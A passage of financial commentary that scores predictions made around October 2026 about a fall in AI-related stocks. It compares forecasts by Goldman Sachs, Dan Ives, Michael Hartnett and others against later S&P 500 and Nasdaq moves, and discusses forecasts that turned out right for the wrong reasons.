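| Goldman Sachs, October 19 | CoreWeave shares worth $106 | Shares fell 14% on November 5 and 12% on December 4 | Probably not due, as such targets usually cover a year |
| Dan Ives, reported October 20 | AI shares will resume their rise | Nasdaq Composite down 8.5% since October 19 | Wrong so far, no date |
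| Michael Hartnett, reported October 20 | Investors may avoid risk for several weeks | S&P 500 fell 10.2% between October 19 and November 20 | Right |
| Kobeissi Letter, October 23 | "Historic opportunity" to buy | S&P 500 down 4.5% | Wrong so far, no date |

The pessimists had done better by early December, but few of them had made forecasts that could easily be proved wrong. Only Klement gave both a price and a date. Only Hartnett's forecast covered a period that had clearly ended, and he said just that investors "might" avoid risk.

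Some forecasts can't be scored. *An investment firm warns the S&P 500 faces a 30% drop* (24/7 Wall St., October 24, 2026) reported an unnamed firm's warning that the index could fall 30% if AI stocks "go bust". If the index fell only 15%, the firm could say that AI stocks hadn't really gone bust.

Klement advised clients to move into food, tobacco and drug companies if the S&P 500 fell below its average of the past 200 days, rather than to sell at once. The index was almost certainly below that average on November 20, but anyone who waited until that day's close to sell missed a 5.6% rise by December 4.

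Banks' targets for the end of 2026 are easier to check, though they date from before October. J.P. Morgan raised its S&P 500 target to 8,000 in August (Reuters, *J.P. Morgan lifts 2026-end target for S&P 500 to 8,000*, 2026), and Barclays raised its target to 7,950 in September (Reuters, *Barclays lifts S&P 500 index’s year-end target to 7,950 on strong earnings*, 2026). After December 4, with 18 trading days left, the index had to rise 9.6% to reach J.P. Morgan's target and 8.9% to reach Barclays'. It had gained 5.6% in one week in November, so neither was impossible, but the index would probably miss both.

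### Right for the wrong reason

The fall in November doesn't prove that a pessimist's historical reasoning was right. The S&P 500 has fallen at least 10% from a high in roughly half of all years since 1980, so someone who predicted a fall that large every October, for no reason, would often have been right within a year.

A forecaster can also be right about a fall but wrong about its cause. Many of the reasons people gave for the November losses, such as the election result and Jensen Huang's resignation, had little in common with the causes of the 1929 or 2008 crashes. Nvidia's shares fell on December 4 after reports that it would file its quarterly accounts late, and after senators had questioned Huang about chips diverted to China.

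The other news that day fits the comparison with 2000 better, because OpenAI's stalled revenue raised doubts about demand for AI. But according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*, the technology analyst Luke Lango thought customers were probably moving to other AI companies, since Anthropic was still growing.

People who expected a repeat of 1929, 2000 or 2008 all expected share prices to fall, so the fall can't show which comparison was right. That depends on whether the other events each comparison implied also happened, such as margin calls for 1929, idle data centers for 2000 or bank losses for 2008.

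A forecast can look good through luck. For example, an investor who sold an S&P 500 fund at the close on January 27, 2025, because the Chinese AI model DeepSeek seemed to make expensive chips unnecessary, could have bought it back 17% cheaper on April 8. But President Trump's tariffs were the main cause of that fall, and AI companies went on to buy more chips than ever.
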